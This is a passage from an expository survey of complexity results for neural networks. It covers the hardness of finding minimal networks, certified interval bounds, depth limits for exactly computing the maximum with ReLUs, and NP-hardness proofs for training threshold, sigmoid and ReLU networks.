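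The allowed error in the example is 1/256. If the formula had no satisfying assignment, only the low bump would remain, and a network with no hidden units that always outputs 0 would be close enough. Because the formula is satisfiable, 0 is too far from the target. Any acceptable network must therefore be nonzero and have a finite integral over the whole input space, and Lee shows that with d inputs this takes at least d + 2 hidden units. With one input, three hidden units are enough to build such a function, such as max(0, 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)), a tent that is zero outside the interval from −1 to 1. The smallest number of hidden units is thus 0 for an unsatisfiable formula and at least d + 2 for a satisfiable one, so an algorithm that computes this number also solves 3-SAT.

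Lee takes the theorem as a justification for choosing network sizes by heuristics, but it supports this less than it may seem to. The allowed error in the reduction is 2^(−n−d−3), which halves with every added variable, so the theorem does not establish hardness for a fixed tolerance such as 0.01. It also does not rule out an efficient method that always comes within d + 2 units of the minimum. For ten inputs, that is at most twelve extra units, which few engineers would mind. The hard part is determining whether the target is practically zero, rather than arranging a few units well.

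### A network with a guarantee

Someone may also want a network that is easy to verify with interval arithmetic, which computes output bounds from input bounds one operation at a time. The true outputs always lie within the computed bounds. If all outputs within those bounds give an image classifier the same class, then no change in brightness within the input bounds can change its answer. However, the computed bounds can be much wider than the true range of outputs.

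How wide they are depends on the weights, even when the function is the same. The networks

1 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) and max(0, 1 − x) − max(0, −x)

both output 1 for negative x, fall in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stay there. For x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives the correct range, 0 to 1, for the first network. For the second it gives −1 to 2, because it combines the largest value of one term with the smallest value of the other, although no single x produces both. Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, use a similar pair of networks to explain why the classical theorems are not enough here. They proved that ReLU networks can approximate every continuous function on a compact set in such a way that the interval bounds are also nearly correct.

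Wang and colleagues extended this to almost every activation function in use, including the sigmoid. For every continuous function on a compact set and every δ > 0, some network has interval bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. Their construction cuts the function's range into thin slices. For each slice, it uses units that detect the fine-grid boxes on which the function lies above that slice. Detecting one box takes only 2m + 1 units for m inputs, but a grid with ten steps per input contains 55 intervals along each input, and so 55^10 boxes for ten inputs, or about 2.5 × 10^17.

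To find out whether a construction that takes less computation exists, Wang and colleagues studied the simpler task of finding a network's minimum and maximum output to within δ, when its inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. If δ is at least ½, answering ½ for both always suffices. For every δ below ½, the task is both NP-hard and coNP-hard. CoNP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose "no" answers have short proofs, such as deciding whether a formula is true under all assignments.

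The proof compiles a 3-SAT formula into a network, much as in the example above, but with smooth units and inputs that can be fractions. The values of a variable and its negation add up to 1, and a value of 0.6 or less counts as false, so the two can never both count as true. Wang and colleagues choose the weights so that the network's maximum is above ½ + δ if the formula is satisfiable and at most ½ − δ if it is not. Even an estimate of the maximum that is off by as much as 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1, would therefore be enough to solve 3-SAT.

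Suppose an algorithm could efficiently convert any network into one with nearly correct interval bounds. Running interval arithmetic once on the new network, with every input between 0 and 1, would then reveal the original network's range. So no such algorithm exists unless P = NP. The same argument applies to any other efficient way of computing bounds. A designer who has an accurate and stable network may therefore still be unable to turn it into one whose stability is easy to prove. Like Lee's theorem, this is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out efficient constructions for targets with more structure, or methods that build the network and its proof together.

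### A fixed number of layers

Fixing the number of layers can make a task impossible, however much computing time is available. The standard test case is the maximum of n numbers. One hidden layer can approximate it as closely as desired on a bounded region, so the difficulty arises only if the network must equal it exactly, on all inputs. For two numbers, one hidden layer with three ReLUs is enough:

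max(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₁) + max(0, x₂ − x₁).

A network can find the maximum of n numbers by comparing them in pairs and passing the larger of each pair to the next layer, until one number is left. This takes log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot exactly compute the maximum of three or more numbers. For example, the function max(0, x₁, x₂) has creases along three rays that meet at the origin. Each ReLU in a single hidden layer produces a crease along an entire straight line, equally sharp at every point, so a sum of them cannot have a crease along only half of a line.

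The maximum matters because every function that a ReLU network can compute can be built from maxima. ReLU networks with d inputs compute exactly the continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces, and Shuning Wang and Xusheng Sun proved in 2005 that each of these functions can be written by adding and subtracting maxima of d + 1 linear functions. A network design for the maximum of d + 1 numbers therefore gives a design for every such function, with the same number of layers.

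Christoph Hertrich and colleagues conjectured that the tournament uses the fewest possible layers. Egor Bakaev and colleagues disproved this with a network that computes the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers instead of three. In July 2026, Rueß and colleagues extended this to twelve numbers by a computer search in exact arithmetic (*Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*). In October 2026, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues proved that two hidden layers are enough for any number of inputs, and so for every function that a ReLU network of any depth can compute (*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*).

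Brunck and colleagues translate the problem into geometry. The maximum of n numbers corresponds to a simplex, the generalization of a triangle with n corners. Adding functions corresponds to adding shapes point by point, and taking a maximum corresponds to taking a convex hull. Two hidden layers can produce pyramids whose base is a parallelogram or its higher-dimensional counterpart. Their proofs add and subtract such pyramids until only the simplex and some lower-dimensional pieces remain, then handle those pieces by induction. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote a version of one of the two proofs, and the proof assistant Lean has checked that version.

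The shallow networks are far larger than the tournament. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) simplifies the construction into the Caterpillar Net and gives a formula for its widths.

| Numbers | Tournament: hidden layers | Tournament: ReLUs | Caterpillar Net: first layer | Caterpillar Net: second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 16 | 9,702 |
| 10 | 4 | 31 | 56 | 1.25 × 10^12 |

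Zimmermann notes that his rule for the output weights is computationally intractable for large n, but his remark concerns only that rule. It is not known whether networks with two hidden layers have to be this large. Safran (2026) proved in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* that their width must grow at least in proportion to n², so a hundred numbers require more than 1,200 units.

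The result also depends on which numbers may serve as weights. Brunck and colleagues allow all fractions, and one of their constructions divides by n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Christian Haase, Hertrich and Georg Loho proved in 2023 that Hertrich's conjecture is true if all weights must be integers. No network with two hidden layers and integer weights computes the maximum of six numbers, but Cheng (2026) shows in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima* that one computes exactly twice that maximum.

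Gennadiy Averkov and colleagues proved that a network whose weights have finitely many decimal or binary digits needs at least log₃ n hidden layers, rounded up, to compute the maximum of n numbers. Computers store weights in binary, so even if all other arithmetic were exact, a network on a computer would need at least three hidden layers to compute the maximum of ten numbers.

These limits on depth are theorems about which weights exist, so they would hold even if P = NP. Minimizing size and providing a guarantee might not be hard if P = NP, because their difficulty comes from having to know how the target behaves on all inputs at once. A compiler avoids that difficulty by translating one gate at a time, without determining whether the circuit ever outputs a 1.

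## Why is fitting a small network to examples NP-complete?

Ordinary training starts with a list of labelled examples and, usually, an architecture someone has already chosen, but no circuit for a compiler to translate. The loading problem is to decide whether any weights make that architecture fit every example. Judd (1988), in *Neural Network Design and the Complexity of Learning*, compares it to filling in the missing words of a sentence when their positions are already fixed.

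Judd proved that the loading problem is NP-complete by a reduction from 3-SAT. *Book Review* (Honavar, 1992), which reviews Judd's 1990 book on the subject, lists several very restricted versions that are still hard. The problem remains NP-complete for networks with at most two layers and at most three inputs per unit. It also remains NP-complete if the network only has to get 67 per cent of the examples right, or if there are at most three examples.

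In Judd's problem the architecture is part of the input, so the reduction can choose an awkward wiring for each formula. The reduction needs only three examples, so most of the difficulty must come from the wiring. An engineer who uses the same regular architecture for every task could reasonably hope to avoid that difficulty.

### One threshold unit or three

Blum and Rivest (*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, 1988) proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given list of examples is NP-complete even for a network with a regular architecture. Their network has n binary inputs, two hidden threshold units that each receive all the inputs, and a threshold unit as output. This is the layout of the XOR network with n inputs instead of two, so it has 2n + 5 weights. The network always has three units, and only the number of inputs and the number of examples grow.

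A single threshold unit is much easier to fit exactly. With coefficients w and threshold t, it must satisfy w·x ≥ t for every example x labeled + (output 1) and w·x < t for every example labeled − (output 0). The examples are known numbers, so each condition is a linear inequality in the unknowns w and t. Linear programming, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, finds a solution or establishes that there is none in polynomial time. Höffgen, Simon and Van Horn (1994) call this well known in *Robust Trainability of Single Neurons*. But if no weights fit all the examples, finding the best weights is also intractable, as Hush (1999) points out in *Training a Sigmoidal Node Is Hard*.

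Fitting a network with two hidden units is hard because we don't know which unit should handle which example. Suppose the output unit computes AND, so the network outputs 1 only when both hidden units do. Both hidden units must then accept every + example, and at least one of them must reject each − example. If we knew which unit should reject which example, we could find the weights with two separate linear programs. But a hundred − examples allow 2^100 assignments, or about 10^30. Blum and Rivest's theorem implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case of this problem unless P = NP.

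### From splitting a set to fitting a network

The proof translates set splitting into the loading problem. The input to set splitting is a set of elements and a list of subsets, and the problem is to decide whether the elements can be divided into two groups so that no listed subset falls entirely within one group. For example, a teacher faces this problem when dividing pupils between two classes so that every circle of friends has a member in both. László Lovász proved that set splitting is NP-complete.

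For n elements, Blum and Rivest use n inputs, one per element, and the following examples:

- the origin, where every input is 0, has the label +;
- for each element, the point with a 1 for that element and 0 elsewhere has the label −;
- for each listed subset, the point with a 1 for each of its members and 0 elsewhere has the label +.

Assume for now that the output unit computes AND. Then some weights fit these examples exactly when the set can be split.

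Suppose first that there is a split into groups S₁ and S₂. In the first hidden unit, we set the threshold to −½ and give an input the weight −1 if its element is in S₁ and n if it is not. We set up the second hidden unit the same way, using S₂. Every element belongs to one of the groups, and the unit for that group has a sum of −1 on the element's − example, so it rejects the example. At the origin both sums are 0, so both units accept it. A listed subset has at least one member outside S₁, which adds n to the first sum, and at most n − 1 members inside S₁, which each subtract 1. The first sum is therefore at least 1. The same argument applies to the second sum, so both units accept every + example.

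Now suppose that some weights fit the examples. We put an element in S₁ if the first unit rejects its − example, and in S₂ otherwise, in which case the second unit must reject it. The first unit accepts the origin, where its sum is 0, so its threshold t is at most 0. If S₁ contained all of a listed subset, each member's weight would be below t. Since t is at most 0, the sum of those weights would also be below t, and the first unit would reject the subset's example, which is labeled +. This is a contradiction. The same argument applies to S₂ and the second unit, so the two groups are a valid split.

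If the elements are 1, 2 and 3 and the subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the groups {2} and {1, 3} split both subsets. The rule then gives the weights (3, −1, 3) for the first unit and (−1, 3, −1) for the second. On (1, 1, 0), the example for {1, 2}, both sums are 2. On (0, 1, 0), the example for element 2, the first unit's sum is −1, and that unit rejects the example.

If we add the subset {1, 3}, no split exists, because two of the three elements must share a group and every pair is now on the list. The network can't fit the examples either. Its two hidden units have to reject three − examples, so one unit rejects two of them, and it then also rejects the + example for that pair.

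### Making the output unit compute AND

The output unit can also compute other functions, so the network can sometimes fit the examples even when no split exists. No split exists in the example with all three pairs, where the − examples have exactly one input equal to 1 and the + examples have none or two. Suppose one hidden unit outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at most 0.5, and the other outputs 1 when the sum is at least 1.5. If the output unit computes OR, the network fits all seven examples.

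Blum and Rivest prevent this by adding three inputs and six examples. The new inputs are 0 in all the earlier examples, and the original inputs are 0 in the six new ones. On the new inputs, 101 and 011 are labeled +, while 100, 010, 001 and 111 are labeled −. The origin, 000, is already labeled +.

A threshold unit cannot compute XOR or its opposite, so the output unit can compute only three kinds of function. It can output 1 for exactly one of the four combinations of hidden outputs, which amounts to AND after reversing the signs in a hidden unit where necessary. It can output 1 for exactly three combinations, which likewise amounts to OR. Or it can ignore at least one hidden unit, in which case a single hidden unit would have to classify all the examples correctly.

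The new examples rule out everything except AND. Blum and Rivest state this without proof, but three sums are enough to show it:

000 + 101 = 100 + 001

000 + 011 = 010 + 001

101 + 011 = 001 + 111

Each line has two + examples on the left and two − examples on the right. With OR, after reversing signs if necessary, both hidden units accept all the − examples, and each + example is rejected by at least one unit. Since there are three + examples and only two units, one unit rejects two of them. Those two form the left side of one of the lines. The unit's weighted sums on the left then total less than twice its threshold, while those on the right total at least twice its threshold. But the two totals must be equal, because the points on each side have the same sum. The same contradiction rules out a single unit that separates all the + examples from all the − examples.

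When a split exists, the network can still fit all the examples, including the extra ones. We give the three new inputs the weights (1, 1, −1) in the first hidden unit and (−1, −1, 1) in the second, and keep the threshold of −½. In the table, we check every example for the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The network outputs 1 when both sums are at least −½.

| Original inputs | New inputs | Label | First sum | Second sum |
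|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | + | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 000 | − | 3 | −1 |
| 010 | 000 | − | −1 | 3 |
| 001 | 000 | − | 3 | −1 |
| 110 | 000 | + | 2 | 2 |
| 011 | 000 | + | 2 | 2 |
| 000 | 101 | + | 0 | 0 |
| 000 | 011 | + | 0 | 0 |
| 000 | 100 | − | 1 | −1 |
| 000 | 010 | − | 1 | −1 |
| 000 | 001 | − | −1 | 1 |
| 000 | 111 | − | 1 | −1 |

A set with n elements and m listed subsets becomes a problem with n + 3 inputs and n + m + 7 examples, so the translation is fast. The loading problem for this network is also in NP, because if any weights fit, weights with moderately few digits fit too, and a computer can check them quickly. The lemma that links fitting to proper learning then implies that no efficient algorithm can properly PAC-learn this class of networks unless RP = NP.

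Blum and Rivest add that the problem stays NP-complete if every weight must be 1 or −1, and even if the two hidden units can differ only in their thresholds.

### Points that are not binary

Nimrod Megiddo had already shown that it is NP-complete to decide whether two hyperplanes, the counterparts of planes in any number of dimensions, can separate two sets of points so that one set lies on the accepted side of both. His points can have any whole-number coordinates, and Blum and Rivest note that his proof breaks down when every coordinate must be 0 or 1, so they needed a different reduction for their three-unit theorem. Even so, later papers sometimes treat Megiddo's result as the source of that theorem. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (Boob, Dey and Lan, 2018), for example, describes the two problems as equivalent.

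In *On the Complexity of Polyhedral Separability*, Megiddo encodes true and false in the coefficients of two hyperplanes. For each variable, four points on one axis force the matching coefficient to lie between 6 and 7 in one hyperplane and between −7 and −6 in the other, so the two hyperplanes represent opposite assignments of true and false. A condition that joins six variables or negations by "or" becomes one more point, which requires a sum of six coefficients, with suitable signs, to exceed −30. The sum is below −36 if all six terms are false and above 6 − 35 = −29 if at least one is true.

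Both hyperplanes have to pass this test, so the formula must stay true when every variable flips. Megiddo ensures this by replacing each variable of a 3-SAT formula with the XOR of two new variables, which doesn't change when both flip.

He also showed that separation takes polynomial time if the number of inputs d and the number of hyperplanes k are both fixed. At most d + 1 of the points are enough to determine each hyperplane worth trying, up to a limited number of further choices, so m points leave on the order of m^(k(d+1)) combinations. For a hundred points and two hyperplanes, that is about 10^12 with two inputs and 10^44 with ten. When the number of hyperplanes is fixed, the difficulty therefore comes from the number of inputs, and trying every combination is already impractical with ten. In the plane, the problem becomes NP-complete again if the number of lines can grow.

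### Smoother units

Blum and Rivest left open the case of sigmoid units, whose output changes gradually, as gradient descent requires. *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions* (DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag, 1995) proved that fitting is NP-complete for a network with two hidden units and a threshold output unit. Each hidden unit outputs 0 if its weighted sum is negative, the sum itself if it is between 0 and 1, and 1 if it is larger.

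DasGupta and colleagues also start from set splitting, with subsets of three elements. But where both hidden units are on the sloped parts of their activation functions, the network can add the two sums, which gives it a third half-space. A fit may therefore divide the elements into three groups instead of two. They prove that one can always move the elements of the third group into the other two without putting any of the three-element subsets wholly inside either. The problem stays NP-complete even when every weight must be −2, −1 or 1.

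DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) point out in *On a Learnability Question Associated to Neural Networks with Continuous Activations*, an earlier version of the work, that a moderate number of examples is enough because the VC dimension of these networks grows slowly. The obstacle is therefore not a shortage of data.

Loading cannot be NP-complete for every sigmoid. DasGupta and colleagues cite bounded, smooth activation functions with which two hidden units can fit any set of examples, so the answer to the loading problem is always yes. These functions are extremely artificial, like the ones that let a network of fixed size approximate everything. For the standard sigmoid, DasGupta and colleagues conjectured that loading is NP-complete but did not prove it. DasGupta and Hammer later proved a related result for two hidden sigmoid units in *On approximate learning by multi-layered feedforward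 circuits*. If the network's outputs for the two classes must differ by a clear margin, it is NP-hard even to get the share of correctly classified examples to within some constant factor of the best possible.

Šíma (2002) proved in *Training a Single Sigmoidal Neuron Is Hard* that, even for a single sigmoid unit, it is NP-hard to find weights whose total squared error is within 1 of the lowest possible value. One completely wrong example contributes an error of 1, so the problem is hard even without requiring high precision. For the average error over the examples, the tolerance is 5/(12n), where n is the number of inputs. With a hundred inputs, that is about 0.004.

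Linear programming still works when a threshold unit can separate the examples. It finds the direction of the weights, and a steep enough sigmoid then brings the error as close to zero as desired. The hard cases are those in which every choice of weights gets at least one example wrong. Šíma's tolerance for the average error shrinks as the number of inputs grows, but Vu, in *On the infeasibility of training neural networks with small squared errors*, showed that for several classes of networks, it is also computationally hard to meet a fixed tolerance that does not depend on the amount of data.

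Restricting the weights to a finite list can itself make training hard. *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* (Doron-Arad, 2024) proved that training under this restriction is NP-hard even with a single example, one input and units that output their weighted sums unchanged. This case is easy with real weights. The hardness comes from lists that contain very large numbers, and Doron-Arad notes that engineers who round weights to save memory can choose more convenient lists.

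### Changing the network or the inputs

Blum and Rivest advised looking for another network or another encoding of the inputs. In one of their examples, the output unit computes the XOR of two hidden units, and training the network is NP-complete if inputs can take three values. Let u and v be the weighted sums of the two hidden units minus their thresholds. The XOR depends only on whether u and v have opposite signs, and so on the sign of uv. Multiplying out uv gives a weighted sum of the original inputs and their pairwise products. A single threshold unit that receives those products as extra inputs can therefore fit everything that the XOR network can fit, and linear programming finds its weights. A hundred inputs require about five thousand products. The loading problem for the XOR network is still as hard as before, since the single unit may also fit examples that the XOR network cannot,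 but this doesn't matter to someone who only wants a good predictor.

DasGupta and colleagues recommend methods that change the architecture during training, for instance by adding units. Hush and Šíma object that many such methods train one new unit at a time, and the best weights for even one unit can be hard to find. Hush adds that it may be intractable to use these methods to construct the compact networks that Barron proved exist. But a method that adds units does not need the best weights at every step, and Hush accepts that heuristic or randomized methods may succeed with high probability.

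Judd looked for easy-to-load architectures among networks with limited depth, unlimited width and many outputs. Each output depends on a set of units, its "support cone", and neighbouring cones can overlap. According to *On the complexity of loading shallow neural networks* (1988), loading takes polynomial time if the pattern of overlaps is a tree or a narrow strip, but it is NP-complete if the pattern is a two-dimensional grid. If the depth can grow, loading can be NP-complete even when the wiring is regular. *Loading Deep Networks Is Hard* (Šíma, 1994) proved this for a family of regular triangular architectures, which Judd had left as an open problem.

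These theorems all concern the worst case, and the training examples in their reductions encode other problems. The proofs therefore don't rule out Honavar's suggestion that real data may be easier, either because similar inputs usually have similar labels or because the data have a spatial structure, as images do.

In *Constant-Time Loading of Shallow 1-Dimensional Networks*, Judd later tested random data on networks whose support cones form a row. Judd gave each output its own processor and measured how many cones a processor must examine before it can safely fix what one unit should compute. For a threshold unit in the first of three layers, the average was below two, regardless of the network's width. Medium-length lists of examples were the hardest, because a short list leaves many choices open and a long one soon settles them. But fitting these networks takes only linear time even in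 the worst case, so the experiment does not show that random data make an NP-complete case easy.

The theorem for three units also doesn't settle whether larger networks are hard to fit. Two hidden units cannot fit the three pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, but three can, with each unit rejecting one element. However, Blum and Rivest proved that loading stays NP-complete with as many as n² hidden units if the output must compute AND. The hard lists must then contain more than n² different − examples, because one threshold unit can always cut a single corner off the cube of binary inputs. For ReLU networks, Boob and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that works when there are as many hidden units as examples.

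## How hard is it to train ReLU networks?

Blum and Rivest's theorem is about threshold units and does not automatically apply to ReLUs. Several papers cite it as proof that training ReLU networks is NP-hard, but Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, say it is unclear to them how the ReLU result would follow from the theorem. ReLU networks needed separate proofs, most of which appeared from 2018 on.

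Most of these results concern a list of n examples and a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of k ReLUs and one output. Unit j adds aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ) to the output. Multiplying wⱼ and bⱼ by a positive number and dividing aⱼ by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so we can assume every aⱼ is 1 or −1.

The difficulty of training depends on which quantities can grow. The last column of the table gives the assumption under which a result rules out a fast algorithm. The assumptions FPT ≠ W[1] and NP ≠ ∃ℝ are explained later.

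| Problem | What is fixed | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit, one ReLU | k = 1 | Polynomial time | None |
| Least squared error, one ReLU | k = 1 | NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| Exact fit, two or more ReLUs | k (any value from 2 up) | NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| Exact fit, two inputs | d = 2 | NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| Exact fit, four ReLUs | k = 4 | W[1]-hard in d, so no running time f(d)·n^c | FPT ≠ W[1] |
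| Least error, one output | d and k | Polynomial time | None |
| Least error, several layers, each hidden unit feeding one other unit | The whole architecture | Polynomial time | None |
| Exact fit, two inputs and two outputs | d = 2 | ∃ℝ-complete, so not in NP | NP ≠ ∃ℝ |
| Error below a bound, any depth, weights of limited length | Limit on the digits | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |

### One ReLU and two ReLUs

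Linear programming can fit a single ReLU exactly, as it can a single threshold unit. If the ReLU's output coefficient is 1, an example with a positive label y requires w·x + b = y, and one with label 0 requires w·x + b ≤ 0.

If no exact fit exists, finding the weights with the least squared error is NP-hard. Goel and colleagues prove this by a reduction from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible that together contain every element. For example, suppose a company wants to hire as few translators as possible to cover four languages. Translator 1 speaks Arabic and Bengali, translator 2 speaks Bengali and Chinese, and translator 3 speaks Chinese and Danish. The best choice is translators 1 and 3, who together speak all four languages.

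The ReLU has no bias, but it has one input per translator and a fourth input that supplies constants. A weight of −1 on a translator's input means "hire" and 0 means "do not hire". The outputs in the table are for the weights (−1, 0, −1, 1).

| Example | Inputs | Label | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bengali | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Danish | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
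| Translator 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Translator 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Translator 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Constant | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU fits a language's example correctly only if the company has hired someone who speaks that language. Each translator hired adds 0.01 to the squared error, so the total here is 0.02, the lowest possible. In larger problems, Goel and colleagues repeat the language examples until leaving out a language adds more error than hiring every translator. The least error then gives the smallest number of translators needed. With a more elaborate reduction, they show that even getting within a certain factor of the least error is NP-hard, and this factor grows with the size of the data.

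Exact fitting is already NP-hard with two ReLUs. The proof builds on a reduction by Vu, which for two units starts from set splitting, the problem Blum and Rivest used. Each element's point is labeled 1, and each listed subset's point is labeled 0. With the elements 1, 2 and 3 and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, two ReLUs with the weights (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1) fit all five points if the network adds their outputs. Because each element's point is labeled 1, the element must have a positive weight in at least one unit, which determines its group. If a whole subset were in one group, that unit's sum on the subset's point would be positive and the output could not be 0.

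A network that can also subtract units might fit the examples without a valid split. Goel and colleagues prevent this by adding examples that a network can fit only if it adds all its units. The same idea works for any fixed number k of ReLUs, with k groups instead of two. It also rules out approximation within any factor, because an algorithm whose error was always at most, say, a thousand times the minimum would have to find an exact fit whenever one exists.

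It is easier to get within a fixed amount ε of the lowest possible average error if the weights and labels are bounded. For a network of k ReLUs, Goel and colleagues give a randomized algorithm that takes 2^(O(k⁵/ε²)) steps, times a polynomial in the number of inputs and examples. The algorithm draws a random sample of about k⁴/ε² examples, which represents the full data well enough, and tries every way of switching each unit on or off for each sampled example. For one ReLU and ε = 0.1, the exponent is on the order of a hundred, regardless of the number of inputs.

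### Trying every way to split the examples

In these reductions, the number of inputs grows with the size of the problem. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that finds the best weights in polynomial time if the numbers of inputs and ReLUs are both fixed.

Training is easy once we know which examples switch each ReLU on. A unit outputs w·x + b when it is on and 0 when it is off, so the network's output on each example is a linear expression in the unknown weights. The requirements that units be on or off are linear inequalities, so minimizing the squared error is a convex problem, and every local minimum is also global. The algorithm tries every combination of output signs and every way to split the examples, solves a convex problem for each, and keeps the best answer.

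Suppose we train one ReLU with one input on three examples, with labels 1, 0 and 2 at x = 0, 1 and 2. The ReLU can be on only to one side of a point, so there are six ways to split the examples into those where it is on and those where it is off. The table shows the best result for each split when the output coefficient is 1.

| Examples where the unit is on | Best function | Total squared error |
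|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 |
| x = 2 | max(0, 2x − 2) | 1 |
| x = 1 and 2 | max(0, 2x − 2) | 1 |
| All three | max(0, 0.5x + 0.5) | 1.5 |
| x = 0 | max(0, 1 − x) | 4 |
| x = 0 and 1 | max(0, 1 − x) | 4 |

With the coefficient −1, the output is never positive, so the best result is 0 everywhere, with an error of 5. The algorithm therefore solves twelve convex problems and returns max(0, 2x − 2). A method that adjusts the weights in small steps could get stuck at max(0, 1 − x). That function fits two of the examples, and at x = 2 its output stays at 0 under any small change to the weights, so the error there doesn't change.

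Each ReLU splits the examples by a hyperplane. With n examples and d inputs, there are only about n^d splits to try per unit, as in Megiddo's method for separating points. The running time for k ReLUs is therefore 2^k · n^(dk), times a polynomial. With a hundred examples, two inputs and two ReLUs, that means solving about 4 × 10^8 convex problems. With ten inputs instead of two, it means solving about 4 × 10^40.

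Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, found a gap in the original argument. Arora and colleagues claim that there are at most twice as many splits as ways to choose d of the n points. For three points in three dimensions, this bound gives two splits, but planes can split the points in all eight ways if they are not on one line. Brand and colleagues prove that one can list all the splits in n^(O(d)) steps, so the algorithm still works.

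The algorithm also shows that training with one output is in NP, as *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) points out. The signs and splits serve as a short proof that a computer can check by solving one convex problem.

### Two inputs and many ReLUs

Arora and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could train a network in time polynomial in the number of examples and the number of ReLUs if only the number of inputs is fixed. Froese and Hertrich proved in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2024) that no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, even when the network has two inputs and the goal is an exact fit.

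Their reduction uses the function

max(0, x₂ + 2) − max(0, x₂ + 1) − max(0, x₂ − 1) + max(0, x₂ − 2).

The function is 0 when x₂ is below −2, rises to 1 at x₂ = −1, stays there until x₂ = 1, and falls back to 0 at x₂ = 2. Its graph over the plane is a straight, flat-topped ridge, which Froese and Hertrich call a levee. Replacing x₂ with x₂ − sx₁ makes the levee run along a line of slope s.

The training examples force each group of four ReLUs to form one levee through a given point. Further examples, labeled 0 and placed between the permitted directions, restrict each levee to a few slopes. A levee can therefore represent a choice among a few options.

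Froese and Hertrich translate a version of 3-SAT in which each condition lists three variables, exactly one of which must be true. Each variable gets a levee with two possible directions, one for true and one for false. Each condition gets a levee with three possible directions, each selecting one of its variables as the true one. For every variable in every condition, they place an example with the label 1 where the condition's levee, in the direction that selects the variable, would cross the variable's levee in the direction for false. The output there is 0 if neither levee passes through the point and 2 if both do. Fitting the example therefore requires exactly one levee to pass through the point, so each condition selects a variable if and only if that variable is true.

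A formula with three conditions and five variables becomes a problem with 32 ReLUs and 279 examples. Adding inputs that are always 0 extends the theorem to any fixed number of inputs above two, and a similar construction works for threshold units.

The number of ReLUs has to grow for this reduction to work, because the method of Arora and colleagues runs in polynomial time when that number is fixed. It must also stay below the number of examples, because a network with 279 ReLUs could fit the 279 examples whatever their labels.

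### Can the number of inputs leave the exponent?

The running time n^(dk) is polynomial for fixed d and k, but its degree rises with both. In parameterized complexity theory, a problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in f(p)·n^c steps, where p is a chosen quantity called the parameter, f is any function, and the exponent c does not depend on p. This growth can be much milder than when the exponent rises with p. For p = 10 and n = 1,000, an FPT running time of 2^p·n is about a million steps, while n^p is 10^30.

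The standard example of a problem that seems not to be FPT is finding a clique of p people among n, with p as the parameter. Trying every group of p people takes about n^p steps. A problem is W[1]-hard if an FPT algorithm for it would yield one for the clique problem. FPT ≠ W[1] is the assumption that the clique problem has no FPT algorithm. It is at least as strong as P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm would find cliques of every size.

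Froese and Hertrich proved that fitting data exactly with four ReLUs is W[1]-hard, with the number of inputs d as the parameter. They start from a problem close to Megiddo's, in which two hyperplanes must separate a set Q from a set P, so that every line segment between a point in Q and a point in P crosses at least one of them. In the hard cases, any solution can be arranged so that Q lies in one of the four regions and P only in the two neighbouring ones. Points in Q are labelled 1 and points in P are labelled 0. Given two such hyperplanes, two ReLUs make the output rise from 0 to 1 just past one hyperplane, and two more subtract a similar step at the other. On one part of P the two steps cancel, and on the other part neither applies, so the network fits the labels.

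To make sure that every fit comes from a solution, they add two examples on each segment, one very close to each end and with the same label as that end. The labels along the segment are then 1, 1, 0, 0. The function must bend downwards to leave the value 1 and upwards to level off at 0, so the segment crosses the hyperplane of at least one subtracted ReLU and at least one added ReLU. Since there are four ReLUs in total, one kind has at most two, and the hyperplanes of that kind separate the two sets.

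Vincent Froese, Christoph Hertrich and Rolf Niedermeier had proved earlier that the problem is W[1]-hard even for a single ReLU if some error is allowed. Froese and Hertrich left open whether an FPT algorithm exists for exact fits with two or three ReLUs.

Exact fitting becomes FPT, with d and k together as the parameter, if the network's output is restricted to a plain sum of its units. The function is then convex and has at most 2^k linear pieces. Froese and Hertrich's algorithm takes the examples one at a time and tries each piece that the example could lie on. Each choice adds an equation for the weights. Convexity lets the algorithm detect when earlier choices already determine where an example belongs, so every choice it still has to make removes at least one degree of freedom. The weights have only k(d + 1) degrees of freedom, so the running time is 2^(O(k²d)) times a polynomial whose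 degree does not depend on d or k.

### More layers and more outputs

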